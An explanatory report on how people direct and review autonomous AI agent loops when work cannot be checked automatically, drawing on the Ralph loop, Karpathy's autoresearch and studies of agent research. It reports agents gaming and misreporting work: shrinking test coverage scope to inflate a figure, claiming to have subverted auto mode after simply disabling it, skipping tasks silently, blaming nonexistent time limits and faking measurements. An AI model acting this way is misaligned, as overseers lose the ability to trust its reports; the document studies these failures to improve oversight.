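# Human direction and review of autonomous AI agent loops when success cannot be checked automatically

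## Agent loops and the places where a person can act

An agent loop is a program in which an AI model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with tools and reads the result, until a stopping rule applies. The tools can be anything software can operate, from a file editor or a web browser to laboratory equipment. Programmers leave such loops running overnight to write code, and AI researchers do the same to run experiments.

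An agent loop can run without a person as long as a computer can tell good work from bad. A *success condition* is a statement of what counts as doing the task well. An *automatic check* is a test or score that a computer can apply, without human judgement, to see whether the work meets that condition. Programmers can use many automatic checks, but there are few or none for an essay, a product design or a promising research question, so the judgement has to come from elsewhere, usually from a person.

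### One cycle, step by step

A run begins with a goal, which a person writes into a prompt or a file. The *harness*, the software around the model, supplies that goal along with context such as instructions, relevant files and a record of what has happened so far. The model picks an action, such as editing a file or running a command. The harness executes the action and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before picking the next action. The loop also needs some way to decide whether to keep or discard a change, and whether to continue. These decisions are separate, so a loop can have a precise rule for keeping changes and no rule for stopping.

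### The Ralph loop

In July 2025 the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley published *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, which describes a technique named after the hapless boy in *The Simpsons*. In its purest form, the technique is one line of shell script that gives a coding agent a file of instructions, waits for the agent to exit, then gives it the same file again, in an endless loop.

Each restart clears the model's context, the text it can hold at once, because Huntley found that results got worse as the context filled up. In his case, the limit was about 170,000 tokens, or word fragments. The code, the specifications, a prioritized to-do list, and notes on how to build and run the project stay on disk between restarts. Huntley's main rule is one item per cycle. The agent reads the specifications and the list, picks the item it rates most important, searches the code in case the item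 already exists, writes it, and runs the tests for that part. If they pass, it updates the list and commits the change (saves it as a permanent version). Huntley used this loop to build a new programming language, CURSED.

Ralph detects improvement through "backpressure", Huntley's word for anything that automatically rejects bad code, such as a compiler, type checker, test or security scanner. Backpressure catches broken code but is much weaker against code that runs but does the wrong thing. Placeholder code compiles, for example, so Huntley had to add an instruction in capital letters against it. Backpressure also doesn't catch a bad specification. Huntley was a month into CURSED before noticing that its specification defined one keyword twice, with opposing uses.

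The original script has no check for whether the work is finished. Eventually the list runs out or the agent goes off track, and from there, Huntley writes, "it's a matter of taste". *Taste* here means the ability to tell which directions and results are worth pursuing without being able to state the full rule. Huntley watched the list closely, threw it away often, and ran a separate planning loop to write a new one. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) reports that Huntley calls leaving the loop on too long "overbaking". One symptom was that a project gained support for post-quantum cryptography that nobody had asked for.

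Other people added stopping conditions to the loop. Pocock's *11 Tips For AI Coding With Ralph Wiggum* recommends a script that caps the number of cycles, typically at 5 to 10 for a small task and 30 to 50 for a larger one, and exits early if the agent prints the word COMPLETE. A plugin from the AI company Anthropic similarly intercepts the agent's attempt to exit and sends the prompt again until the agent prints an agreed phrase or reaches the limit. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* page recommends the plugin for projects with clear success criteria.

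In both versions, the completion signal is the agent's own statement about its work. Pocock describes how this can fail. The task was to write tests for every command in a program, including some that the code marked as internal but Pocock used regularly. After three cycles, the agent reported that it had covered all "user-facing" commands. It had classified the internal commands as not user-facing and set the coverage tool to ignore them, so the coverage figure could rise without the missing tests.

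### Autoresearch

The second example has a much cleaner check. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, released *autoresearch*, a small project for improving the training of a language model. Karpathy (2026) identifies three files that matter. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation, and neither the person nor the agent changes it. The second contains the training code, which only the agent edits. The third, program.md, is a page of plain-language instructions that the person edits.

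The agent changes the training code, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and reads the score. If the score has improved, it keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries something else. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on, in total bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. Lower is better. Dividing by bytes keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes the model's vocabulary, and fixing the training time keeps it fair when the agent changes the model's size. However, results from different computers are not comparable, because a faster machine does more training in five minutes.

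Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reported on a two-day run in which an agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, these sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Roughly 3 in 100 experiments yielded something useful, a rate that is practical only because nobody has to read the failures.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the method's success to a signal that is "scalar and unambiguous", since the loss either went down or it didn't. That signal only measures improvement. Each experiment ends at a five-minute limit, but the score doesn't determine when the run ends. The instructions in program.md, as quoted in a guide by the coding-tool vendor Verdent, tell the agent "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue". *Agentic-imodels* (2026) used almost the same wording in a loop that searched for interpretable prediction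 models, and told the agent to run until someone stopped it manually.

Even here, the agent cannot judge every change by bits per byte alone. According to Verdent, Karpathy also instructs it that a tiny gain is not worth keeping if it adds ugly complexity, and that deleting code without hurting performance is always a win. The metric does not measure ugliness, so the agent has to judge that from a sentence or two describing Karpathy's taste.

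Karpathy, whom Kahn quotes, holds that agents can take on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate" or has a more efficient stand-in. This covers a lot of work, but it leaves out work for which nobody has a metric, and it doesn't ensure that the metric is the right one. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), a study in which agents searched for ways to edit a small model that reads images and text, found that the agent optimised whatever the experiment measured and that no part of the loop checked whether the target was right. The search also narrowed early. One of the larger runs, on Arabic handwriting, tried about four families of edit in 25 passes, and a bigger budget mostly produced more confirmation of ideas the agent already had. The study recommends bringing in a person at these points, for instance to choose between two or three quite different approaches before the agent commits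 to one, and to run the final test so that the agent cannot tune its work to it.

### Five kinds of human input

A person can act before a run, during it or after it, and during it either side may start the exchange.

| Input | When it comes | Who starts it | What the person gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Before the run | The person | A *brief*: the written goal, limits and criteria |
| Steering | While the loop runs | The person | A change of goal, method or priorities |
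| Answer | While the loop runs | The agent, by stopping to ask (*escalation*) | Missing information or a preference |
| Approval | Before a proposed action or plan takes effect | The agent, or a rule in the harness | A yes or a no |
| Review | Once there is work to judge | The person, or a rule in the harness | A judgement of that work |

In both examples, the human mostly contributes direction. Karpathy describes the researcher's job as programming the instruction file and leaving the Python alone. Huntley has a long conversation with the agent about requirements before it writes any specifications. Dex once skipped that effort for a personal productivity tool. One loop turned half a page of ideas into specifications, another built the software, and Dex read neither the specifications nor the code. The result was poor, and the specifications were far from what Dex had wanted. One lesson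 Dex drew is that people who are still exploring probably don't want a Ralph loop.

Steering can have the same content as direction, but it arrives once work exists and the loop is running. Pocock's to-do list makes steering easy because every item has a true-or-false field for whether it passes. To reject a feature, the person sets the field back to false and adds a note. To request something new, they add an item, even in the middle of a run. Unlike an answer, which can only fill a gap the agent noticed, steering is unprompted and can correct a mistake the agent has given no sign of.

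Answers and approvals look alike from the person's chair, since in both cases the agent has stopped and a message is waiting. They differ in who decides afterwards. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can judge when a background agent should go ahead, lists asking for clarification and requesting approval as separate choices, next to continuing, showing progress and escalating. It also records whether the agent means to act as soon as it has its answer or refuses to act until someone authorises it. After an answer, the agent still chooses what to do. With an approval the choice is the person's. (The benchmark treats "escalate" as one option among five; the term more often covers any stop an agent makes on its own initiative to ask a person something.)

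Approval is also widespread in working products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found it in 15 production systems, 4 plugins and 5 academic papers, and describes it as the only one of its safeguard categories that pauses the agent so a human can decide. Some systems add a third button, "edit", which lets the person steer the agent a little by changing the details of an action before approving it.

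Approval and review differ only in timing. When an agent shows a person a change to a file before making it, the person can approve or refuse it. Reading the same change the next morning among forty others is review, and refusing it then means undoing something. When one loop runs inside another, a single decision can be both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes an outer loop that sorts through reported bugs each night and starts an inner loop of up to 20 steps for each one, with a second agent checking the finished fix. A person in the second agent's place would review the inner loop's work and approve the outer loop's next action in the same decision.

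Researchers who label such events for an experiment need firmer rules. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, applies three in order. An event is "control" if it determines whether, how or by whom an action happens. Otherwise, it is "feedback" if it evaluates or corrects an existing plan or output, and "clarification" if it requests or supplies missing information. The label depends on the event's function and timing, not its wording. When an agent asks a person to log in to an account, that is control, because the person now performs the action. When it asks which account to use, that is clarification. "Control" here includes approval and much of steering. It also includes a person doing part of the work, which the table leaves out.

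A *checkpoint* is a planned point at which the loop stops for a person. The kind of input is left open, so the person might review the last stage, approve the next one, or change course. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes two other ways a pause can happen. The agent may ask for input because it is uncertain, or the software that coordinates several agents may call for a human because costs are rising or the behaviour looks odd. The second way is useful because it can work even when nobody foresaw the problem and the agent has no doubts.

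### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

A person *in the loop* takes part in each cycle, while a person *on the loop* shapes and watches the system that runs the cycles. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) distinguishes the two by what people do when they dislike a result. Someone in the loop fixes the result or tells the agent to fix it, while someone on the loop changes the harness so that the next result is better.

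Morris, who works at the consultancy Thoughtworks, prefers the second. Agents produce code faster than people can inspect it, so a person who checks every line becomes the bottleneck. Staying outside altogether and stating only the desired outcome also causes problems, because agents work more slowly and get stuck more often in messy code. This is a good argument for software, where a complaint can often become a new test or rule. It applies less well to work in which people can see that a result is wrong but can't say what rule it broke, since they then have nothing definite to add to the harness.

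In practice people mix the two. Huntley watches the agent's output for bad habits and rewrites the instructions to prevent them, which is work on the loop. But Huntley (2026), in *everything is a ralph loop*, also recommends running the cycles by hand, or with a pause that needs a keypress before the next task. People also use the terms differently. For Pocock, "human-in-the-loop" means running a single cycle and watching it, rather than leaving the keyboard. *Edits Without Abilities* uses the phrase for a person who appears at a few chosen points in a long run, and some of what Morris describes as "on the loop" is called "middle loop" elsewhere. Asking which of the five inputs a person gives, and how often, is usually more informative than using these labels.

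Scales for grading human involvement are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts that Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it, and the car industry has its own levels for automated driving. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues proposed five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), each named after the user's role. An operator directs every action. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, a consultant gives expertise and preferences when the agent asks, and an approver is brought in for risky or consequential steps. An observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch.

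Someone who leaves autoresearch running overnight is an observer on this scale. In the morning, the same person reads the log, rewrites program.md and starts again. That is review and direction, which the observer level doesn't include, so the levels describe part of a run better than a whole project. In a post that Kahn quotes, Karpathy expects even the morning's work to become optional at the large AI laboratories, where humans "(optionally) contribute on the edges".

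## What it means for a task to lack a clear success condition

Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) lists the characteristics of a well-structured problem. The first two are what an automatic check needs, a definite standard and a procedure that a machine can follow to apply it. The procedure must also take a practicable amount of computation, and the necessary information must be available. A task can fail to meet any of these conditions, and what a loop can use instead of a test depends on which condition is missing. People tend to call all such tasks "open-ended", but the term covers at least four different cases.

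### Four cases

Sometimes the goal of a task is clear, but a computer has no way to check whether it has been met. In *WebHarbor* (2026), coding agents rebuild real websites as working copies for other agents to use, and the original site shows what each copy should match. In a pilot of 26 sites, 13 copies had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. The agents often overlooked these defects, but human reviewers readily saw them, so the project uses reviewers in place of an automatic test. The reviewers compare the copy with the original, carry out every task from start to finish, turn each defect into a request the agent can act on, and check the copy again until they approve it.

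For other tasks, people can apply the standard but can't write it down. Most readers can say which of two replies they prefer, but few could give a rule that predicts their choices. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes an attempt to improve a small language model's replies with Karpathy's loop. The model was trained on pairs of replies in which GPT-4 had picked the better one. Its score was the share of unseen pairs on which it agreed with GPT-4's picks. This score was a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what people want that may not match it. Afterwards, 305 people made 1,507 blind comparisons between five versions of the model: the untrained one, two from the loop, and two from a later session with a researcher.

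The score and the human ranking put the four trained versions in the same order except for the top two, which were swapped (a rank correlation of 0.8). Prolific, which sells access to human participants, suggests that near the top, versions scored higher for resembling GPT-4, and participants did complain of replies that were too long or robotic. The evidence is thin because the two best versions were practically level in direct comparison. Still, it suggests that a sensible substitute for a test is to narrow the candidates with a cheap proxy and then have people choose among the finalists by comparing them.

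Unlike an unspoken preference, which exists before the work starts, some goals take shape only as results come in. Simon's example is an architect designing a house. The client supplies a family size and a budget, which aren't enough to judge a drawing by, and most of the other requirements emerge during the work. When the architect considers the heating, he has to think about the target temperature, the coldest weather to expect and the heat loss through the walls. A model of the house shows relations between parts that the plans did not. Each small piece soon becomes a problem with a definite test, but the house as a whole never does. A later decision can also break a requirement that the architect met earlier and has since forgotten. A loop for this kind of work needs a provisional list of criteria in place of a test. It checks the current piece against the list, stops now and then so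 that a person can change the list, and rechecks the finished pieces whenever the list changes.

Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, saw criteria change in this way while nine developers graded a language model's attempts to extract names of things from tweets. Two participants at first failed any output that contained anything other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that *most* of the items be proper nouns. The study calls this "criteria drift" and describes a catch-22 in which people needed criteria to grade outputs but had to grade outputs to find their criteria. *Attune*, a scoring tool presented in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), starts from the same observation and derives criteria from outputs instead of asking for them upfront.

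Those developers may have discovered a preference they already had, or formed one to suit what the model could do. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar drift and leaves the question open. It also reports that some kinds of criteria faded once people saw outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. If the preference already existed, more grading should settle the list of criteria, and the old grades remain valid. If the outputs shape the preference, a new model or prompt can change it, and the people running the loop have to grade again. Shankar and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and doubt that another hour or two of grading would have ended the drift.

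Other tasks have a good test, but its result comes too late to guide the loop. For example, a new AI model's behaviour after deployment would show whether it was safe to deploy, but the developer needs an assessment before then. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists the proxies that researchers use in the meantime, such as honesty tests, probes of the model's internal workings and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much those results reveal about how the model will behave once deployed. The paper counts this among its "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding a reviewer therefore helps less here than it does with a copied website, where a reviewer can see a wrong picture on the page, because no one can directly observe the model's future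 behaviour in its test results.

### Destination-focused and direction-focused work

*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, instead divides work into destination-focused and direction-focused. *Destination-focused* work has a bounded problem and a defined end state, such as a finished program or an analysis report, and the person mainly judges the output. In *direction-focused* work, a researcher picks a line to explore without knowing where it leads, perhaps because a result "smells bad" or a hypothesis looks promising. The person then has to judge the path as well as the output, including which approaches the agents tried, dropped, or never considered, and why. Projects often alternate between the two. Agents explore several lines, the researcher picks one, and work on that line is destination-focused until it raises new questions.

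The agenda assumes that people working towards a destination can test whether they have reached it. That is often true, but copying the websites had a destination and no automatic check. The distinction is about whether an end state exists, which is separate from whether a computer can recognise it.

According to the agenda, direction-focused work is harder to guide partly because no fixed signal shows when it is off course. Scores for partial progress are also less useful, because a promising route may make results worse before it improves them. Autoresearch would discard the first step of such a route.

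An error also spoils the work that builds on it. If each finding suggests three further experiments, a tree four layers deep ends in 81 lines of work, and one wrong finding in the first layer ruins 27 of them. A commenter on the agenda who does interpretability research (the study of how models work inside) says such errors start when agents quickly turn a single finding into a general rule, and that a plausible but wrong rule "can silently poison all subsequent research".

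The researcher must also compare branches and decide which to drop. Autoresearch can rank any two changes by bits per byte, but there is no common scale for comparing a branch that has one strange result with a branch that has several clean but uninteresting ones, so the researcher has to rely on taste.

Faults are hard to trace because the decision that caused one may lie several layers up. The agenda's author had a minor case of this problem when using the coding agent Claude Code to study how someone might subvert its "auto mode". The agent reported success, and the author spent a few turns refining the attack before growing suspicious. The author then searched the history and found that the agent had simply turned auto mode off.

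The lack of a clear success signal makes the other three difficulties much worse. Large software projects also branch, and their errors spread, but a programmer with a reliable failing test can use binary search to find the change that introduced a bug. Searching a thousand changes this way takes about ten runs of the test. A researcher without such a test has to reread the work.

To deal with this, *Human-Guided Agentic Research* proposes work on infrastructure that accurately records what agents did, interfaces that make the record understandable, and frameworks for reasoning about it. The paper distinguishes this work from scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise models more capable than their supervisors. It describes humans as "outmatched" in scalable oversight and "blindfolded" in the problem it addresses. Its diagnosis is based on the author's experience and conversations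 with other researchers, and it calls for user studies that could test that diagnosis.

One of its readers also objected that it focused too much on the failures of current models, since tools built around them quickly go out of date. The author replied that the aim is to learn the principles of a good cockpit, whichever one people end up building. The same reader asked why agents with taste and good faith would need special tools at all. The author conceded that the argument weakens if agents become as capable and aligned as people, but did not expect that soon. People still disagree about whether agents can acquire taste.

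### Three hard cases

The first hard case is code that passes its tests but that a maintainer, the person responsible for a software project, would reject. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation group METR, four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. Some changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. In those cases the goal was clear but the tests were incomplete, so better tests could have caught the fault. Other changes were rejected for wordy code or departures from the project's style, where the standard is only partly written down and maintainers judge the rest on sight. Only the maintainer's reasons show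 which kind of problem led to a rejection.

The maintainers' judgments aren't a fixed standard either. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68%. But they rated about 85% of these changes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement concerned finishing touches. The AI models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, with no feedback. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, which would mean that the instructions were partly responsible for them.

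A web page can meet every written requirement and still look wrong, often because the requirements didn't cover design. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) compared web apps that Claude Code built with and without written design guidance. All 45 runs without it scored exactly 3.0 out of 5 for looks. The 22 runs with the full guidance averaged 4.5, and the 18 with a shorter version averaged 4.7. A different model version, more reasoning effort or a testing tool made no difference to the visual style, which suggests that the pages built without guidance looked plain largely because nobody had asked for anything else.

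However, general design advice can't cover what a particular client will like, and many requirements are never written down. *WebTestBench* (2026) had agents write checklists for testing web apps and found that the agents could take functional items directly from the instructions but missed many more of the implicit ones. A person's first impression can also mislead. In *WebCraftBench* (2026), a rater preferred a polished game page, which crashed once play began, over a plainer page with a working Sudoku. The rater may have cared more about looks, but the vote alone doesn't show whether that was the reason. If the success condition is that people can use the page, someone has to use it to check whether the condition is met.

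The hardest of the three cases is when the best response to a research question is to change it. An agent that does this has failed if judged against the original brief. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a change driven by evidence, where the agent has learned that the question was badly posed, from drift, where the new question only matches what the agent happens to be doing. Their example of drift is a study of the theoretical limits of AI reasoning that turns, one reasonable step at a time, into work on benchmarks for writing prompts.

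*Human-Guided Agentic Research* proposes flagging any search that strays too far from the wording of the original question. Because this would flag breakthroughs as well as lapses, the paper also proposes that the agent justify a new question with evidence and get explicit confirmation before adopting it. The agent's proposal then takes the place of an automatic test. One reader of the paper went further and argued that leaving the goal for something more important "can be the whole point of research". On that view, the brief is only a first guess at the success condition.

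### The task, the brief and the tools

These cases suggest that changing one thing and seeing whether the problem goes away is a practical way to find out where the missing success condition belongs. When a paragraph about design raised the scores for appearance, the gap was in the brief. At other times the gap is in the measuring tools, which can be too strict or too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests in coding benchmarks can be too strict because programmers wrote them to validate one specific change, not to define every acceptable solution. Tools also improve. Bowkis and colleagues class identifying objects in images as a fuzzy task, one that people can judge without being able to specify exactly why an answer is right. Computers now do it routinely, although nobody has written a full rule for what a bus looks like.

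Simon concluded that the line between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague and depends on the solver's power. Chess has a best move in principle, but no player can compute it, so a program maximises an estimate and learns from the opponent's reply how good the estimate was. He wrote that it was only a slight exaggeration to say that well-structured problems don't exist, only ill-structured ones that someone has formalised. Autoresearch, for instance, is a formalised version of "train a better language model".

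Tasks can lack a clear success condition to different degrees. Wang and colleagues rank three kinds of agent work by the feedback they offer. In code generation, feedback is immediate and a test either passes or fails. When an agent operates a computer through its screen or command line, feedback is also immediate but takes more interpreting. In research, feedback is sparse and delayed. A single project can cover the whole range, with some requirements covered by tests, some that a person can check at a glance, and a few that nobody has thought of yet.

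The lack of a clear success condition is partly a property of the task itself. *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), the classic account of this, calls the problems of social policy "wicked", as opposed to the "tame" problems of science and engineering. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because every way of describing it already points towards some solution. It has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. The consequences of a solution keep spreading, so no test of it is ever final. Each attempt also has lasting effects, because a city can't easily undo a motorway it built as a trial.

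Much of Rittel and Webber's account overlaps with cases where goals take shape during the work or the truth becomes known only later, but it adds disagreement about values. They argue that a plural society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of fairness, so a policy can't be simply correct or false. An agent drafting a housing policy could question its user at length and still learn only what that user wants. A longer brief or better measurement wouldn't remove the conflict between that user and the other people the policy affects.

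Most of the work people give to agent loops is milder than that. It is for one client or a small team, who can discard a bad draft and lose only a night's computing. Deploying an AI model on the strength of a mistaken safety assessment is closer to the motorway case, since Bowkis and colleagues argue that it may be too late to correct the first serious error.

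## How agents go wrong when nothing checks their work

The argument that an open-ended loop needs a person has six premises:

1. Without an automatic check, the loop relies on a proxy or on the agent's own judgement.
2. That proxy or judgement departs from what the person wants.
3. The agent does not correct the departure by itself.
4. A person can supply what is missing better than any substitute can.
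5. The person can recognise good work when they see it.
6. The improvement is worth the person's time.

The argument depends on all six premises. For example, if agents reliably noticed and repaired their own mistakes, a person reading along would add little, even with excellent taste. A premise can also hold for some kinds of tasks but not others.

Almost by definition, an agent loop with no test or person to check its results must use a proxy measure or the agent's own judgement to decide which results to keep and when to stop. Whether that fallback goes wrong, and whether the agent then corrects it, are empirical questions about how agents behave.

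### Agents with a test to guide them

Some failures in open-ended work aren't caused by the lack of an automatic test, so it helps to see how agents perform when they have one. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models three times each on 36 long tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics processors. Each task came with a working but deliberately poor starting version, a limit of 2 to 12 hours, and a program that scored every attempt.

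The agents almost always turned their ideas into working code. They also kept most of their progress. Depending on the model, the final score averaged between 80% and 99% of the best score reached during the run. But the solutions mostly adapted or combined known techniques. Of the 252 best solutions, one for each model and task, only three counted as novel approaches. A test therefore keeps a loop from losing much of its progress but doesn't make it inventive, so a lack of new ideas in open-ended research can't be due entirely to the missing test.

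### Two research questions without a test

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, devised a way to grade work that no program can score. In a "shadow evaluation", an agent gets the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question. Ordinary blind review is a weaker measure. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

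The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other, led from the University of Toronto, was about designing an alarm that detects when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. The alarm had to work without the correct answers and stay silent when the data had changed harmlessly.

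Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. Each had five days, $3,000 of model credits, additional credits for graphics processors, its own virtual machine and access to the open web. The agents could check their spending and remaining time at any point, delegate work to subagents, and send drafts to AI reviewers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by one day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

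The personality paper scored 2 out of 6, a reject, and the alarm paper scored 1, a strong reject. Both show how an agent can choose evidence that doesn't answer its question. The personality agent picked five traits by hand, trained models on text typical of each trait, and measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. The reviewer, David Africa, pointed out that this was potentially circular, since the training could raise the word count without giving much control over personality. The alarm agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".

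The agents did much of the rest well. They reviewed the literature, debugged their machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their opening hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. No agent got stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, though 9 of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected one to. The agents also produced a few minor findings that interested the reviewers. One was that training a model on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

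### Five ways the projects failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five failure modes. One was poor judgement about what publishable research requires. Each agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small, artificial or hand-picked data, dropped it when the test failed, and moved on to a more modest one. Because the agents discarded their best ideas first, they tended to be left with the weakest. Agents had been similarly hasty in pilot runs, so the team had told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged they had done enough. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

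The agents also responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, without looking for a new approach. A reviewing subagent, which saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts did later, including the hand-picked traits. By the end, one paper had a 40-line block of hedging that, according to a self-review, "argues with hypothetical reviewers". Part of the trouble was that the reviews listed fatal faults among minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Both agents also relied too much on one lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

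The agents rarely abandoned a bad idea and started again, which a researcher can do even without a new idea. The alarm agent tried and rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on arguing that the alarm couldn't be built the way it had planned, and never returned to the original goal. It could have started a subagent with no memory of the failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they told the agents to produce a paper and gave them no option to abstain, which may have encouraged a paper about a negative result.

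The agents judged their resources poorly. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they were trained on text about people, who work much more slowly.

Finally, the agents acknowledged their instructions early on but later lost track of them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for exceeding the nine-page limit. One agent never used its paid credit for the best reviewing tool.

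These last two failures are weak evidence that the loop needs a person. A computer can count pages, and a harness can keep an agent running while it has money and time left. The team used such a harness when they repeated the alarm project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex. Whenever the agent stopped early, a second copy of the model reviewed the draft and the loop resumed. This time the agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, so little remained for testing the chosen one properly or for writing. The agent did find a dataset with real changes to test its alarm on, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But its experiments were still too small, and it made no novel contribution.

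The agents did correct some of their mistakes. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five. When a second experiment seemed to reverse the alarm paper's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The personality agent ran a comparison that overturned its own main claim. So the premise that agents don't correct themselves is too broad. These agents corrected wrong numbers but not a poor choice of direction.

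Two papers, or five runs counting the pilots and the repeat, are too few to show how often agents fail in this way. Nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days for comparison, and the original authors had taken much longer. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments and the reasoning, not to the amount of work, and that the first two agents didn't use what they had.

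The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But most of the AI reviewers, which had no competing paper, were negative too. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on an early belief.

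Opus 4.8 wrote both graded papers and already has a successor, Opus 5. The pilots, which used Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, had worse writing and shallower literature reviews, so better models may well write better papers. However, the same failure modes appeared with and without extended reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They planned follow-ups on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Their results apply to the agents of mid-2026 and are weak evidence of how long these weaknesses will last.

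### Reports that look better than the work

People who don't watch a run rely on the agent's report to learn how it went. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that these reports are often misleading. In his experience, agents oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He sees this mostly on large or difficult tasks, on work other than ordinary software engineering, and on work whose results a program can't easily check.

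Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". The agent often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so. Agents tended to skip the trickier parts of projects, especially where a gap wouldn't be obvious, and then produce a long list of everything they had done.

When Greenblatt asked the agent whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. It could evidently tell that the work was incomplete but hadn't said so unprompted. It was less forthcoming with an AI reviewer. It might call the missing part future work or blame a time limit that didn't exist, and the reviewer often accepted these excuses.

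Greenblatt suggests that this behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. When work is hard to check, the grader may reward how good it looks. An attempt that quietly leaves out a difficult part can then score higher than one that tries it and visibly fails. The model learns this habit and carries it into ordinary use. Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects it is a jumble of learned habits, not a deliberate plan to deceive.

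This explanation is tentative, and no experiment in the essay isolates the cause. Opus 4.5 may have stopped early partly because it had learned to avoid being cut off, since it often finished just before it ran out of context. The problem was milder in Opus 4.6, which has a larger context. Greenblatt also used the models unusually, in long autonomous runs on very hard tasks, and expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary software to see much less of this behaviour. Greenblatt gives a roughly 70% chance that the problem will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but thinks it very likely that similar behaviour will persist where experts often disagree and checking the work is almost as hard as doing it.

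METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) describes similar behaviour in agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agents routinely found or made up reasons to do a smaller or easier version of a task, and often described their achievements more misleadingly than METR would expect of people. One agent that had to analyse the spectra of 19 candidate components reported measurements for all 19, although it knew that many were fake or duplicates.

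The agents in the shadow evaluations were more candid. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better, and Nguyen praised the alarm paper for documenting its limitations. This may be because the agents' work was repeatedly and critically reviewed, or because Opus 4.8 is newer than the models Greenblatt describes. The papers were still poor research, so making agents report honestly wouldn't be enough to make a project succeed, though it would let a person see sooner that the project is going badly.

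### Finding a flaw and leaving it in

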